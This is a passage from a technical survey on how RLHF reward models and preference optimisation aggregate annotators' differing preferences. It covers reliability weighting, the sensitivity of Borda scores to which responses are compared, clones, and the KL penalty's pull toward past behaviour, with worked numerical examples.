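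Shrinkage remains popular because it improves predictions. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusts a shared reward model to each PRISM participant's use of the scoring scale, with a personal slope and intercept. Using one adjustment for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points when predicting new scores. Separate adjustments reduced it to 23.7, and shrinking them towards a common mean reduced it to 23.3. Other things being equal, each annotator's slope is weighted in that mean in proportion to the number of scores they gave, so label counts enter twice, as in the first row of the table.

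These personal adjustments would be of little use for a vote. A positive slope keeps the shared reward's order, and only one of 1,394 participants had a negative slope. Almost every ballot would therefore repeat the pooled ranking. To produce different ballots, the method has to learn what individuals want as well as how they use the scale.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is designed to supplement an annotator's few labels with those of people with similar tastes, instead of those of the whole population. It links each user to the responses that the user chose or rejected. A neural network passes information along these links, so that users who made similar choices end up with similar representations. A reward model then uses these representations to score responses for each user.

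They tested the method on 10,000 simulated users, divided evenly into two or four groups with different priorities, such as helpfulness and honesty. In one version of the data, every user gave 8 labels when there were two groups and 16 when there were four. In the other, the number varied at random from 1 to 15 or from 1 to 31, with the same averages. The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma, Google's family of language models, predicted these users' choices on new pairs.

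| Groups and size of Gemma model | One reward for everybody | CoPL, equal label counts | CoPL, unequal label counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 2 billion parameters | 61.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% |
| Four groups, 2 billion | 56.2% | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Two groups, 7 billion | 62.0% | 63.9% | 63.5% |
| Four groups, 7 billion | 56.8% | 62.9% | 61.9% |

Unequal counts reduced CoPL's accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. For users who joined after training, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. This suggests that sharing information can largely make up for uneven labelling on average. However, the paper does not report accuracy by label count, so the loss could be larger among the people with the fewest labels. With two groups, a fifth of users gave three labels or fewer. If the entire drop of 0.4 points fell on them, their accuracy would be about two points lower.

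The users' label counts were also unrelated to their groups, so the experiment doesn't cover the case in which volume weighting distorts the result most. Choi and colleagues used each reward function to predict its own user's choices and didn't hold a vote.

In another test, they replaced the network's shared representations with parameters learned separately for each user. Accuracy with four groups and the smaller model fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, barely better than using one reward function for everybody, even though each user had given 16 labels. Votes from such reward functions would mostly repeat the common view.

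How well CoPL represents a new user still depends on how many labels they give. It averages the representations of earlier users who liked some of the same responses, and gives more weight to those whose predicted preferences match the newcomer's labels. Suppose one earlier user's representation gives each of the newcomer's labels a probability of 80%, and another's gives each 20%. At a temperature of 1, the first has four times the weight of the second after one label and about 65,000 times after eight. The newcomer's representation is therefore a blend of several people's tastes after one label and gets much closer to their own by the eighth.

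### Weighting by reliability

Other methods give more weight to annotators whose labels seem more trustworthy. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each annotator in MultiPref and updates these estimates during training. The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference system. The length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B rose from 36.7% under ordinary direct preference optimisation to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B rose from 28.8% to 31.8%.

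These gains are substantial, but they don't show whose influence the method reduced. Answers that suit the judge score higher on a benchmark with a single judge, so the score could rise because the method gave less weight to careless annotators or to people whose tastes differ from the judge's.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also reduces the weight of whole comparisons when reliable annotators disagree about them. This makes sense if the disagreement is noise, but if it comes from conflicting values, training gives the least weight to the pairs on which the choice of aggregation rule matters most. In the running example, the unanimous preference for B over C would keep its full weight, while both comparisons involving A would lose some.

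### Consistent minorities

When reliability means agreement with the model, equally consistent annotators can get different scores. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the agreement between a model and a label on a scale from −1 to 1, as twice the probability the model assigns to the label, minus one. In the running example, all five annotators are perfectly consistent, but under the pooled fit at w = 0.6, the three who favour A have an average agreement of 0.35 and the other two have 0.08.

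Suppose a developer weights annotators in proportion to these averages, a simple rule for illustration that may not be the paper's. The three then hold 86% of the weight, and A overtakes B. After a new fit with these weights, the average agreement of the two falls to −0.22, below the zero that random labels would get. The method makes the minority look unreliable, and each further round would make them look worse.

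Checking annotators against an expert carries the same risk. Suppose an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, the annotator's expected rate of agreement with the expert is (1 + cη)/2, where c runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well their tastes match. If their tastes conflict, more careful work lowers the agreement rate. Even when tastes match, the check can take a lot of work. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to judge how careful each one was.

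*Users as Annotators* measures how attentive chatbot users are without relying on an expert. The developer shows each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If a share μ of people would prefer the stronger model's response, a user with attentiveness η should pick it with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). A user who clicks at random picks it half the time. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style picks the stronger model's response less than half the time. The method only allows values of η from 0 to 1, so the best-fitting value for this user is 0.

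The self-consistency check that Liu and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it does not depend on other people's tastes. An annotator's two answers to the same pair should match at a rate of (1 + η(1 − δ))/2, where δ allows for careful people who waver. The table applies the three checks to two careful annotators with η = 0.9 and to one who guesses every time. It assumes c = 0.5 or −0.5, μ = 0.74 and δ = 0.1.

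| Check | Careful, usual taste | Careful, opposite taste | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the expert | 72.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Picks the stronger model | 71.6% | 28.4% | 50% |
| Repeats own answer | 90.5% | 90.5% | 50% |

The first two checks rank the careful dissenter below the person who guesses. Only the third treats the two careful annotators alike.

Experiments with simulated annotators can miss this failure. *Users as Annotators* tested its filter on 400 simulated users who differed in attentiveness but shared one reward model, so the filter had no dissenters to misclassify. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by one to six percentage points. This shows that the filter can remove random labels. *Users as Annotators* suggests clustering users when their preferences for the two models differ.

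Self-consistency also has limits as a basis for weighting annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same content twice, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But PRISM has only 683 cases for roughly 1,400 participants, so at least half of them have no repeated item from which a developer could calculate a consistency score.

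The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms were more permissive, by 13 points on average. Weighting by consistency would therefore make the combined judgement stricter, even though the measure never compares one annotator's opinion with another's. It also can't detect people who consistently interpret a question differently from others, such as by taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive instead of informative. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

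A developer can also sort annotators into types before judging their reliability. Another baseline in *BA-DPO* trains three policies, then uses votes the policies did not train on to estimate the probability that each annotator belongs with each policy. Such a method could put the two annotators who rank B over C over A into their own type, where each would look reliable. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each type, and a lone dissenter who fits no type would still look unreliable.

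## How the choice of responses to compare changes the result

Changing which other responses are included in the comparisons can change how the pooled fit ranks the same responses, even when the annotators, their preferences and their weights stay the same. A Borda score measures how often a response beats a rival drawn from the comparison distribution, so it can change when the rivals change. Developers rarely choose that distribution deliberately. They usually generate the responses with a model they already have, so the distribution is whatever that model tends to write. If the model often refuses risky questions, annotators will have many refusals to compare. In the basic setting of *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), both responses come from the reference policy.

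### How refusals decide between the other two answers

In the running example, annotators with a share w of the total weight rank the full answer (A) first, the partial answer (B) second and the refusal (C) last. The rest rank B first, C second and A last. Let c be the share of refusals among the compared responses, so A and B together make up 1 − c.

Each annotator contributes to a response's Borda score the share of responses they rank below it, with the response itself counted as half. For someone who ranks A over B over C, A's contribution exceeds B's by (1 − c)/2. For someone who ranks B over C over A, B's exceeds A's by (1 + c)/2, because all the refusals lie between the two. A therefore has the higher score when

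w · (1 − c)/2 > (1 − w) · (1 + c)/2

which simplifies to

c < 2w − 1

The reward follows the Borda order, so it puts A above B exactly when this condition holds. At w = 0.6, the threshold is 20%. How the other responses divide between A and B doesn't matter.

| Old model's mix of A, B and C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Higher reward | Reward lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | A | 0.21 |
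| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | Tie | 0 |
| One third each | 0.567 | 0.633 | B | 0.31 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.575 | 0.725 | B | 0.76 |

If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, the trained policy at β = 0.1 answers A about 89% of the time in the first case and B more than 99.9% of the time in the last. The two cases differ only in how often an old model produced C, which no annotator ranks first.

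The condition can be written as w > (1 + c)/2, which combines annotator weights and past data. A's supporters need just over half of the weight if the old model almost never refused, two thirds if it refused a third of the time, and three quarters if it refused half the time. In the earlier example where A's supporters give 200 labels each and the others give 100, w is 0.75 under volume weighting and 0.60 under equal weighting. The choice of weighting therefore changes the winner only if c is between 20% and 50%. A wins under both weightings if c is below that range, and B wins under both if c is above it.

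The calculation assumes that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. If the developer picks pairs directly, the Borda theorem no longer applies, but one can still solve for the best fit. For example, if w = 0.6 and annotators compare C equally often with A and with B, A comes first only if more than half of all comparisons are between A and B.

Gölz and colleagues show that when the compared responses are not drawn independently, there is no limit to how much average utility the pooled fit can lose in the worst case, even if the level of consistency among annotators is fixed. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LM Arena, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Its ranking can therefore depend on which models are paired.

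### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The pooled fit violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because its order of A and B depends on where annotators place C, not just on how they order A and B. In the table above, the winner also changes while all five rankings stay the same. Arrow's condition doesn't strictly cover that case, because it concerns changes in how people rank a fixed list of items, not changes in how often each item appears.

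Defenders of Borda reply that C is relevant. The two annotators who prefer B to A rank C in between, while the three who prefer A to B rank A and B next to each other. This is some evidence that the two care more about the difference between A and B, and a rule that uses only the rankings of A and B ignores this evidence.

This evidence can mislead, however, because both sets of utilities given earlier fit these annotators' rankings. In Case 2, the two who prefer B lose 1.0 when they get A, while the three who prefer A lose only 0.1 when they get B, so C's position correctly suggests that the two have the stronger preference. In Case 1, the two lose 0.2 and the three lose 0.8, so the same suggestion is wrong. The number of responses ranked between two others is a good measure of strength of preference only if those responses are spread fairly evenly over each person's scale of utility.

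Even if C's position is accepted as evidence, there is no reason for C's frequency to determine how much that evidence counts. When half the compared responses are refusals, each supporter of B has three times as much influence on the order of A and B as each supporter of A. When a tenth are refusals, the ratio falls to about 1.2, even though the annotators' feelings are the same. A developer could defend a particular frequency by choosing the comparison distribution as a benchmark, such as a fixed set of answers that covers the reasonable options. A Borda score would then measure how often people prefer a response to a typical reasonable answer. An old model's outputs would provide such a benchmark only by chance.

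### Near-copies of one answer

Language models often express the same answer in many slightly different ways. Social choice theorists call such near-identical candidates clones, and a voting rule is independent of clones if adding them doesn't change which kind of candidate wins. The Borda rule does not have this property. Gölz and colleagues note that copying a response many times has the same effect as sampling it more often.

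The effect can be hard to predict. If A, B and C each appear once and are compared equally often at w = 0.6, B wins. Adding three more copies of B puts A ahead of every copy of B, because refusals fall from a third of the responses to a sixth, which is below the 20% threshold.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a version of independence for reward learning. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one gives the two near-copies rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing response's reward by more than δ. The definition assumes that the recorded win rates match the true ones, because extra labels on a near-copy can be useful when data are scarce.

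The ordinary fit fails this test. To repair it, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight v(y), equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other compared response. They then minimise

L_v(r) = − Σ_y Σ_z v(y) · v(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ_y v(y) · r(y)²

The last term is a small penalty on large rewards. The rest is the population loss from the Borda proof with v in place of D, so the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda scores that weight each rival by how distinctive it is. If annotators' preferences change gradually with distance, this method is robust to approximate clones.

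Suppose a scale of caution from 0 to 1 puts A at 0, B at 0.5 and C, a refusal, at 1. Each response is weighted by the share of the scale that is closest to it, so A gets 0.25, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.25. If a paraphrase of the refusal is added at 0.98, it gets a weight of 0.25 and the original keeps 0.01, for a total of 0.26. The share of the total weight that A's supporters need then rises only from 62.5% to 63%. Without the correction, it would rise from 67% to 75%.

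The researchers tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and it also simulated the annotators. 40% of the simulated annotators preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were nearly the same as the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

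The ordinary fit gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. The second dataset had more food-like responses, which favored art because 70% of annotators prefer art to food, while only 40% prefer romance to food. If annotators always followed their tastes, art's Borda score would rise from 0.50 to 0.55 and romance's would fall from 0.53 to 0.50. With the weighted loss, the average rewards barely changed and romance stayed first.

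This shows that the problem can occur in a trained network and that the weights can fix it. The researchers deliberately added the clones and simulated the annotators, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show how often clones change results in practice.

The method also requires a measure of similarity, and that measure can decide the winner. Placing B at 0.7 instead of 0.5 on the scale of caution would lower C's weight from 0.25 to 0.15, and at w = 0.6 A would win instead of B. The boundaries of the response space matter too. With B at 0.5, extending the scale to 1.5 to allow for answers more cautious than C would raise C's weight from 0.25 to 0.5. In the Paris experiment, romance stayed first under two choices of response space, but that experiment covered only one question with three clear topics. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method shifts the work from detecting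 duplicates to specifying when responses count as close. Ordinary text embeddings, which turn texts into vectors, may place "take 10 mg" very near "take 100 mg", although annotators would not treat those as copies.

Clones cause a different problem when annotators pick the best of several responses. Developers then commonly assume that the chance of choosing y is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the list. This implies that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on the list, which is another condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices and leave "dog" at one half. With equal rewards, the model predicts one third for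 each.

Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each list contains two versions of the first kind and one of the second. The choices then divide 30%, 30% and 40%, and the fitted reward for the less popular kind is higher than for either version of the other by log(4/3), about 0.29. With one answer of each kind, the more popular one would have the higher reward, by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

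Xu and colleagues reproduced this with answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" Their simulated annotators preferred GPT-4's informative answers to GPT-3.5's short ones about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training list held one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

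They suggest converting such choices into pairs, with the chosen response beating each of the others. That would not help in the 60–40 example, because the less popular answer would still beat each version of the more popular one by 40 to 30. Full rankings, such as those the InstructGPT team collected, avoid the problem because everyone in the 60% would rank both versions above the less popular answer.

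### Responses that no earlier model wrote

If a response y never appears in the comparisons, the data don't determine its reward. In the Borda proof, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) contains the factor D(y), which is zero for such a response, so changing r(y) has no effect on the loss. A real reward model still assigns y a reward, which depends on the responses it was trained on and on the model's design.

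Suppose a fourth response, E, answers in full and adds thorough safety advice. All five annotators would prefer it to A, B and C, but the old model never wrote anything like it. A reward model scores responses linearly on two features, completeness and caution, with A at (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.5), C at (0, 1) and E at (1, 1). In the three responses annotators saw, any gain in caution came with an equal loss of completeness. The labels therefore determine only the difference between the two weights, but E's score depends on their sum.

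Developers often add a small penalty on large weights, which fixes the sum at zero. At w = 0.6, with all pairs compared equally often, A gets a positive reward t, B gets 0, C gets −t and E gets 0. The response everyone would like best therefore ties with the partial answer, and more labels on A, B and C would not change that.

Rare responses cause a milder version of this problem. If the old model writes a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 responses, 10,000 comparisons (20,000 responses) will include about 20 examples. If annotators are evenly split on that kind of answer, the standard error of its win rate is about 11 percentage points. Labels on similar responses can reduce the uncertainty, but only if annotators judge those responses alike. Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for Nash learning, the error from limited data grows as the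 rarest response becomes rarer.

### Changing the comparisons or their weights

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on responses from the current model. In the running example with uniform comparisons, the first round of training at β = 0.1 produces a policy that answers B about 95% of the time, A about 5% and C almost never. Annotators in the second round therefore compare only A and B, and A wins by 60 to 40. The second round thus ranks A above B, the reverse of the first round, although nobody's preferences have changed.

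Fitting only the new labels would leave C's reward undetermined, so the developer has a reason to keep the old ones. If the developer keeps them, A overtakes B once the new labels comparing A with B number more than a third of all the old labels. With fresh sampling, the result therefore depends on how many rounds the developer runs and how much old data remains. Fresh sampling also requires the current model to still produce enough variety to compare, and it can't supply labels on an answer like E until some model writes it.

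Using several source models widens the range of answers, as long as the models don't share the same habits. The comparison distribution is then a mixture of the models' responses, and the proportions chosen also affect the result. If one model refuses 50% of the time and another 5%, A wins at w = 0.6 only if the first model supplies less than a third of the responses. Adding a human-written answer such as E would widen the range further, but someone has to think of that answer.

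Reweighting changes the comparison distribution without new labels. If the developer wants Borda scores relative to a target distribution T, each comparison of y and z gets the weight

T(y) · T(z) / [D(y) · D(z)]

For the old model that refuses half the time, a target of equal thirds gives comparisons between A and B twice the weight of comparisons with C. B still wins because C's share, a third, is above the 20% threshold. With a target of 10% refusals, comparisons between A and B get nine times the weight of those with C, and A wins. Reweighting therefore makes it possible to choose the mix of responses deliberately instead of leaving it to accident, but it doesn't determine which target is right. Fitting the same labels under several plausible targets would at least show whether the order of A and B depends on the target.

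The formula also requires that D be known and be positive wherever T is positive. When D(y) is very small, a few labels get very large weights and the result becomes unstable. The clone-robust loss avoids estimating D by using distances between responses instead. This amounts to assuming that people would judge each uncompared response like the nearest compared one, so a single odd response in an empty region can get a large weight.

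Ye and colleagues' method uses knowledge of the source policy in another way. They first train a flexible auxiliary model to predict annotators' choices. They then draw many new pairs from the policy, label them with the auxiliary model, and use these labels to correct for chance variation in which pairs the annotators saw. The correction averages to zero, so it reduces random error without changing the reward that the fit approaches as data accumulate. They report that 77–81% of their method's responses to HH-RLHF prompts were preferred to the baselines' responses. But if the old model refused a third of the time, the method would still put B ahead of A, only more reliably.

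A developer can also reduce the dependence by changing the voting rule. If the label on each pair records only the majority's choice, a Condorcet winner y comes first under any comparison distribution D that includes all the responses. Because y beats every other response, its score is 1 − D(y)/2, while any response z that loses to it scores at most 1 − D(y) − D(z)/2. In the running example, A would win however often the old model refused. If there is no Condorcet winner, the distribution can still affect which response comes first.

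Nash learning uses the win rate on each pair directly, so with enough labels on every pair, how often each pair is compared doesn't affect the result. For a single prompt without a KL penalty, exact copies of a response don't affect it either, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can change the resulting lottery however close they are. Both alternatives also lose the information about strength of preference that Borda gets from C's position.

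## How past data pulls the result toward past behaviour

Even a perfect reward function would not make the trained policy follow annotators' current preferences, because the last stage of training also penalises distance from the reference policy. The reference policy comes from older data, often produced by other people. The trained policy can therefore have a status-quo bias, meaning that it favours what earlier systems or people produced more than annotators' preferences support.

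### How imitation builds the reference policy

The reference policy is usually the model at the end of supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example responses, either by paying people to write them or by taking them from the logs of an earlier system, and trains the model to make them as probable as possible. If n_y of the N examples for a prompt give response y, training maximises

Σ_y n_y · log π(y)

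This sum is largest when π(y) = n_y/N, so an unrestricted policy gives each response a probability equal to its share of the examples. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) rely on the same property in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, where a model trained on a mixture of sources reproduces the mixture.

The reference policy imitates each style in proportion to the number of examples, not the number of writers. Suppose one writer supplies 600 of 1,000 examples, all in an old style, and four others supply 100 each in a new style. The reference policy then uses the old style 60% of the time, although four of the five writers use the new one. Logged outputs from an earlier model can skew the data further, because the model can supply far more examples than any writer.

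Giving each annotator equal weight in the later comparisons doesn't change the old style's 60% share in the reference policy, because those weights affect only the reward. If the comparisons split evenly, both styles get the same reward and the trained policy keeps the old style at 60%, whatever the value of β. To change the reference policy, the developer would have to weight the examples by writer, which would lower the old style's share to 20%.

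That correction gives the new style too much weight if the same five people also act as annotators and prefer their own styles. In that case, the new style wins 80% of comparisons. At β = 1, the trained policy uses it 73% of the time with the original reference and 94% with the corrected one. The second figure exceeds 80% because the same tastes count twice, once in the examples and once in the labels.

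### What the KL penalty does to a 60% majority

Now suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a new response to an old one, and the reference policy gives the old one 90%. The new response's reward lead is log(0.6/0.4), so by the closed form its odds in the trained policy are

(0.1/0.9) · 1.5^(1/β)

The policy produces the new response 14% of the time at β = 1, about half the time at β = 0.18, and about 87% of the time at β = 0.1. A developer who wants the policy to match the annotators' 60% preference could set β to 0.156, but that value works only for prompts with this reference. In the table, the annotators' preference stays at 60% while the reference varies.

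| New response in the reference | Trained policy at β = 1 | At β = 0.156 | At β = 0.1 | β that would give 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 60% | 87% | 0.156 |
| 30% | 39% | 85% | 96% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 60% | 93% | 98% | 1 |
| 80% | 86% | 98% | 99.6% | None |

If a share p of annotators prefers the new response and the reference gives it probability q, the value of β that reproduces p is

β = logit(p) / [logit(p) − logit(q)], where logit(t) = log(t/(1 − t))

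This value changes with q, so no single β reproduces the annotators' shares on prompts with different references. In the last row, no positive β works, because training can only raise the probability of the response with the higher reward, and the reference already gives that response more than 60%.

The penalty can also override a unanimous preference. In the running example with uniform comparisons and w = 0.6, the fitted rewards are 1.55 for the partial answer B, 1.24 for the full answer A and 0 for the refusal C. If an old model refuses 80% of the time and gives A and B 10% of the time each, the trained policy at β = 1 still refuses 49% of the time and gives B only 29% of the time, although all five annotators prefer B to C. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never refuses.

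Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on KL distance would not remove the pull toward past behaviour, because the two are equivalent. Gölz and colleagues prove that every policy trained with a penalty is also the best policy within some KL limit.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that this bias comes from the training objective and would persist even with a perfectly accurate reward. For two responses, the policy matches the reward's preferences when β = 1 and the reference gives both the same probability. Replacing KL with another distance measure from the same family still leaves the reference in the formula for the trained policy. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the objective is still biased.

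They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy practically disregards minority preferences. It can happen in two ways, and the remedies conflict. One cause is a lopsided reference. If the reference gives a response 0.1%, the trained policy gives it only 5.5% at β = 0.1, even when 60% of annotators prefer it. The other cause is a small β. With an even reference and β = 0.1, a response that 70% prefer gets more than 99%. Raising β helps with the second problem and makes the first one worse. (Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use the term for training without any penalty, which puts all the probability on the highest reward.)

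The proposed remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a term R(π) that makes the best policy's probabilities proportional to exp(r). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero at those probabilities gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

and the solutions are R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants do not affect the optimum, because C₂/π has the same average under every policy. What remains is −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The new objective is equivalent to a KL penalty at β = 1 with a uniform reference.

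The method produced poor text when applied directly. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's own words are under the model, and lower values usually indicate more natural text. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. One response from Llama-2-7B repeated "thank" hundreds of times. Almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model cannot score them reliably. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference policy is at least a threshold α, and keep the KL penalty for the rest, so the reference policy still determines which responses count as natural language.

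They tested this conditional version on a public version of HH-RLHF. For pairs of responses, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and those implied by the reward divided by β, where zero is a perfect match. The table shows the result for the best of three thresholds in each case.

| Model and β | Ordinary penalty | Conditional preference matching | Reduction |
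|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B, 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The paper's headline improvement of 29% to 41% uses the best setting for each model, and a large mismatch remained even at those settings. Entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama at β = 1, although the method rewards variety. These figures are probably averages per token (a word or part of a word), and the responses were more than twice as long, so the figures do not show whether whole responses became less varied.

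A deeper problem is that the method matches preferences between exact texts, while people disagree about kinds of answer. In the 60–40 example, if the new answer has one wording and the old answer has three, preference matching gives the new answer a probability of 1.5/(1.5 + 3), or 33%. Near-copies therefore distort this method as they do the Borda rule. The same problem makes the evidence of collapse hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference usually gave one response in each pair nearly all the relative probability, and suggest differences in length as a cause. Ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.6 each make a text about 165 times less likely, whatever view it expresses.

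In their 2025 paper on voting axioms, Xiao and colleagues treat preference matching as an axiom and add two more, preference equivalence and group preference matching. The first two require the result to preserve the ratios between preferences where possible, and the third requires fairness across subgroups. They report that RLHF satisfies the first two but fails the third. This does not contradict the earlier paper, because the new analysis mainly concerns the reward model, before RLHF applies the KL penalty.

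*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts the collapse but doesn't remove its cause. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads the policy to make probabilities proportional to rewards. For example, two outcomes with rewards of 3 and 2 would have probabilities of 60% and 40%. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero and can be negative, so a developer would first have to convert them, for instance by taking exp(r).

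### Training without a reference, or with several

In direct preference optimisation, the reference slows change during training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that how strongly each label moves the policy depends on how far the policy's preference between the two responses exceeds the reference's. If the reference gives the old response 90% and the policy has reached an even split, then at β = 1 a label for the new response has a weight of 0.1 and a label for the old one has a weight of 0.9. Even if 60% of labels favour the new response, their net effect is to move the policy back toward the old one. Without a reference, both weights would be 0.5.

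Reference-free methods remove this term. Raheja and Pochhi describe two, SimPO and ORPO. SimPO scores a response by its log-probability divided by its length and requires the preferred response to score higher than the other by a margin. ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one stage. Neither reproduces annotators' shares in general. For example, if SimPO is used without its margin on two 100-token responses, with a 60–40 split and a scale factor of 2.5, the best fit sets the log-odds of the majority's choice to (100/2.5) · 0.405, or about 16, so its share is more than 99.99%. Past data still matters, because these methods commonly start from a pretrained or fine-tuned model and learn from responses that earlier models wrote.

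Removing the reference does not make the starting point neutral either. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that, for actions of equal length, scoring without a reference is equivalent to using a uniform one. In its example, a small model learns from a larger "teacher" that chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%. Symmetric comparisons without a reference flatten this split to 50–50. The flattening helps if the 90% is an outdated habit but does harm if it reflects skill.

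Using several reference models can reduce the influence of any one of them. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies KL penalties in both directions. A weighted sum of the usual penalties, KL(π ‖ π_i), has the same effect as a single reference equal to the normalised geometric mean of the π_i. With the reverse penalties, KL(π_i ‖ π), the single reference is the ordinary average instead. If two equally weighted references give the new response probabilities of 0.1% and 50%, the geometric mean gives it about 3% and the ordinary average gives it 25%. Under the usual penalty, a response is ruled out if any one reference gives it zero probability. The developer must also choose how much each reference counts, so the question of weights arises again.

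### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train a model, then use it as the reference for the next round. If the reward and β stay the same, T rounds have the same effect as one round at β/T, because the factors exp(r/β) multiply. In the 60–40 example at β = 1, the new response's probability rises from 14% after one round to 46% after five, 87% after ten and 99.7% after twenty. The original reference has less influence after each round, and the probability keeps rising past the 60% of annotators who prefer the new response.

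The first model still influences the result after any number of rounds of retraining. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses models that repeatedly retrain on the outputs people select from them. The process converges to the responses with the highest reward among those the first model could produce, and keeps their original proportions. Two equally good answers that start at 90% and 10% therefore stay in that ratio, and an answer that starts at zero never appears.

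*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adds a second selector. A model's owner filters the model's outputs, and the public then decides which of the rest to share and preserve. If some responses are best for both, only those survive. If there are none, the owner's favourites survive and the public can choose only among them. The paper proves that no such process can have all three of these properties: it keeps responses that only one side ranks best, treats both sides symmetrically and gives results independent of the starting distribution. In the two cases of disagreement that the paper analyses, the process always eliminates one side's distinctive favourites, so giving up the other two properties would not bring them back, although the paper presents the result as a choice about which property to give up.

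These models assume that preferences are fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. Wei and colleagues analyse a case in which users' preferences drift toward the current model's output after each round. When training uses only selected model outputs, any response with a large enough initial advantage eventually takes over, an effect they call "winner lock-in".

A simplified version of the 60–40 example shows how the KL penalty can decide this race. The share of people who prefer the new response starts at 60% and, after each round, moves a tenth of the way toward that response's share of the policy's outputs. At β = 1, the new response rises from 10% to 18% of outputs in three rounds. By then, support has fallen to 48%, so the next round lowers its share of outputs, and it eventually disappears. At β = 0.1, the first round raises it to 87% of outputs, and it wins. Both cases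 start with the same majority, but the stronger penalty slows the new response enough for it to lose that majority.

Mixing enough fixed reference data into every round prevents lock-in. Wei and colleagues prove that the system then has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. That equilibrium depends on the choice of reference data. With fixed preferences and their choice-sharpness parameter at 1, their general bound guarantees a single equilibrium only if selected model outputs make up less than about 0.7% of the training data. The bound covers worst cases, so much less reference data may be enough in practice.

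### Labels from earlier periods

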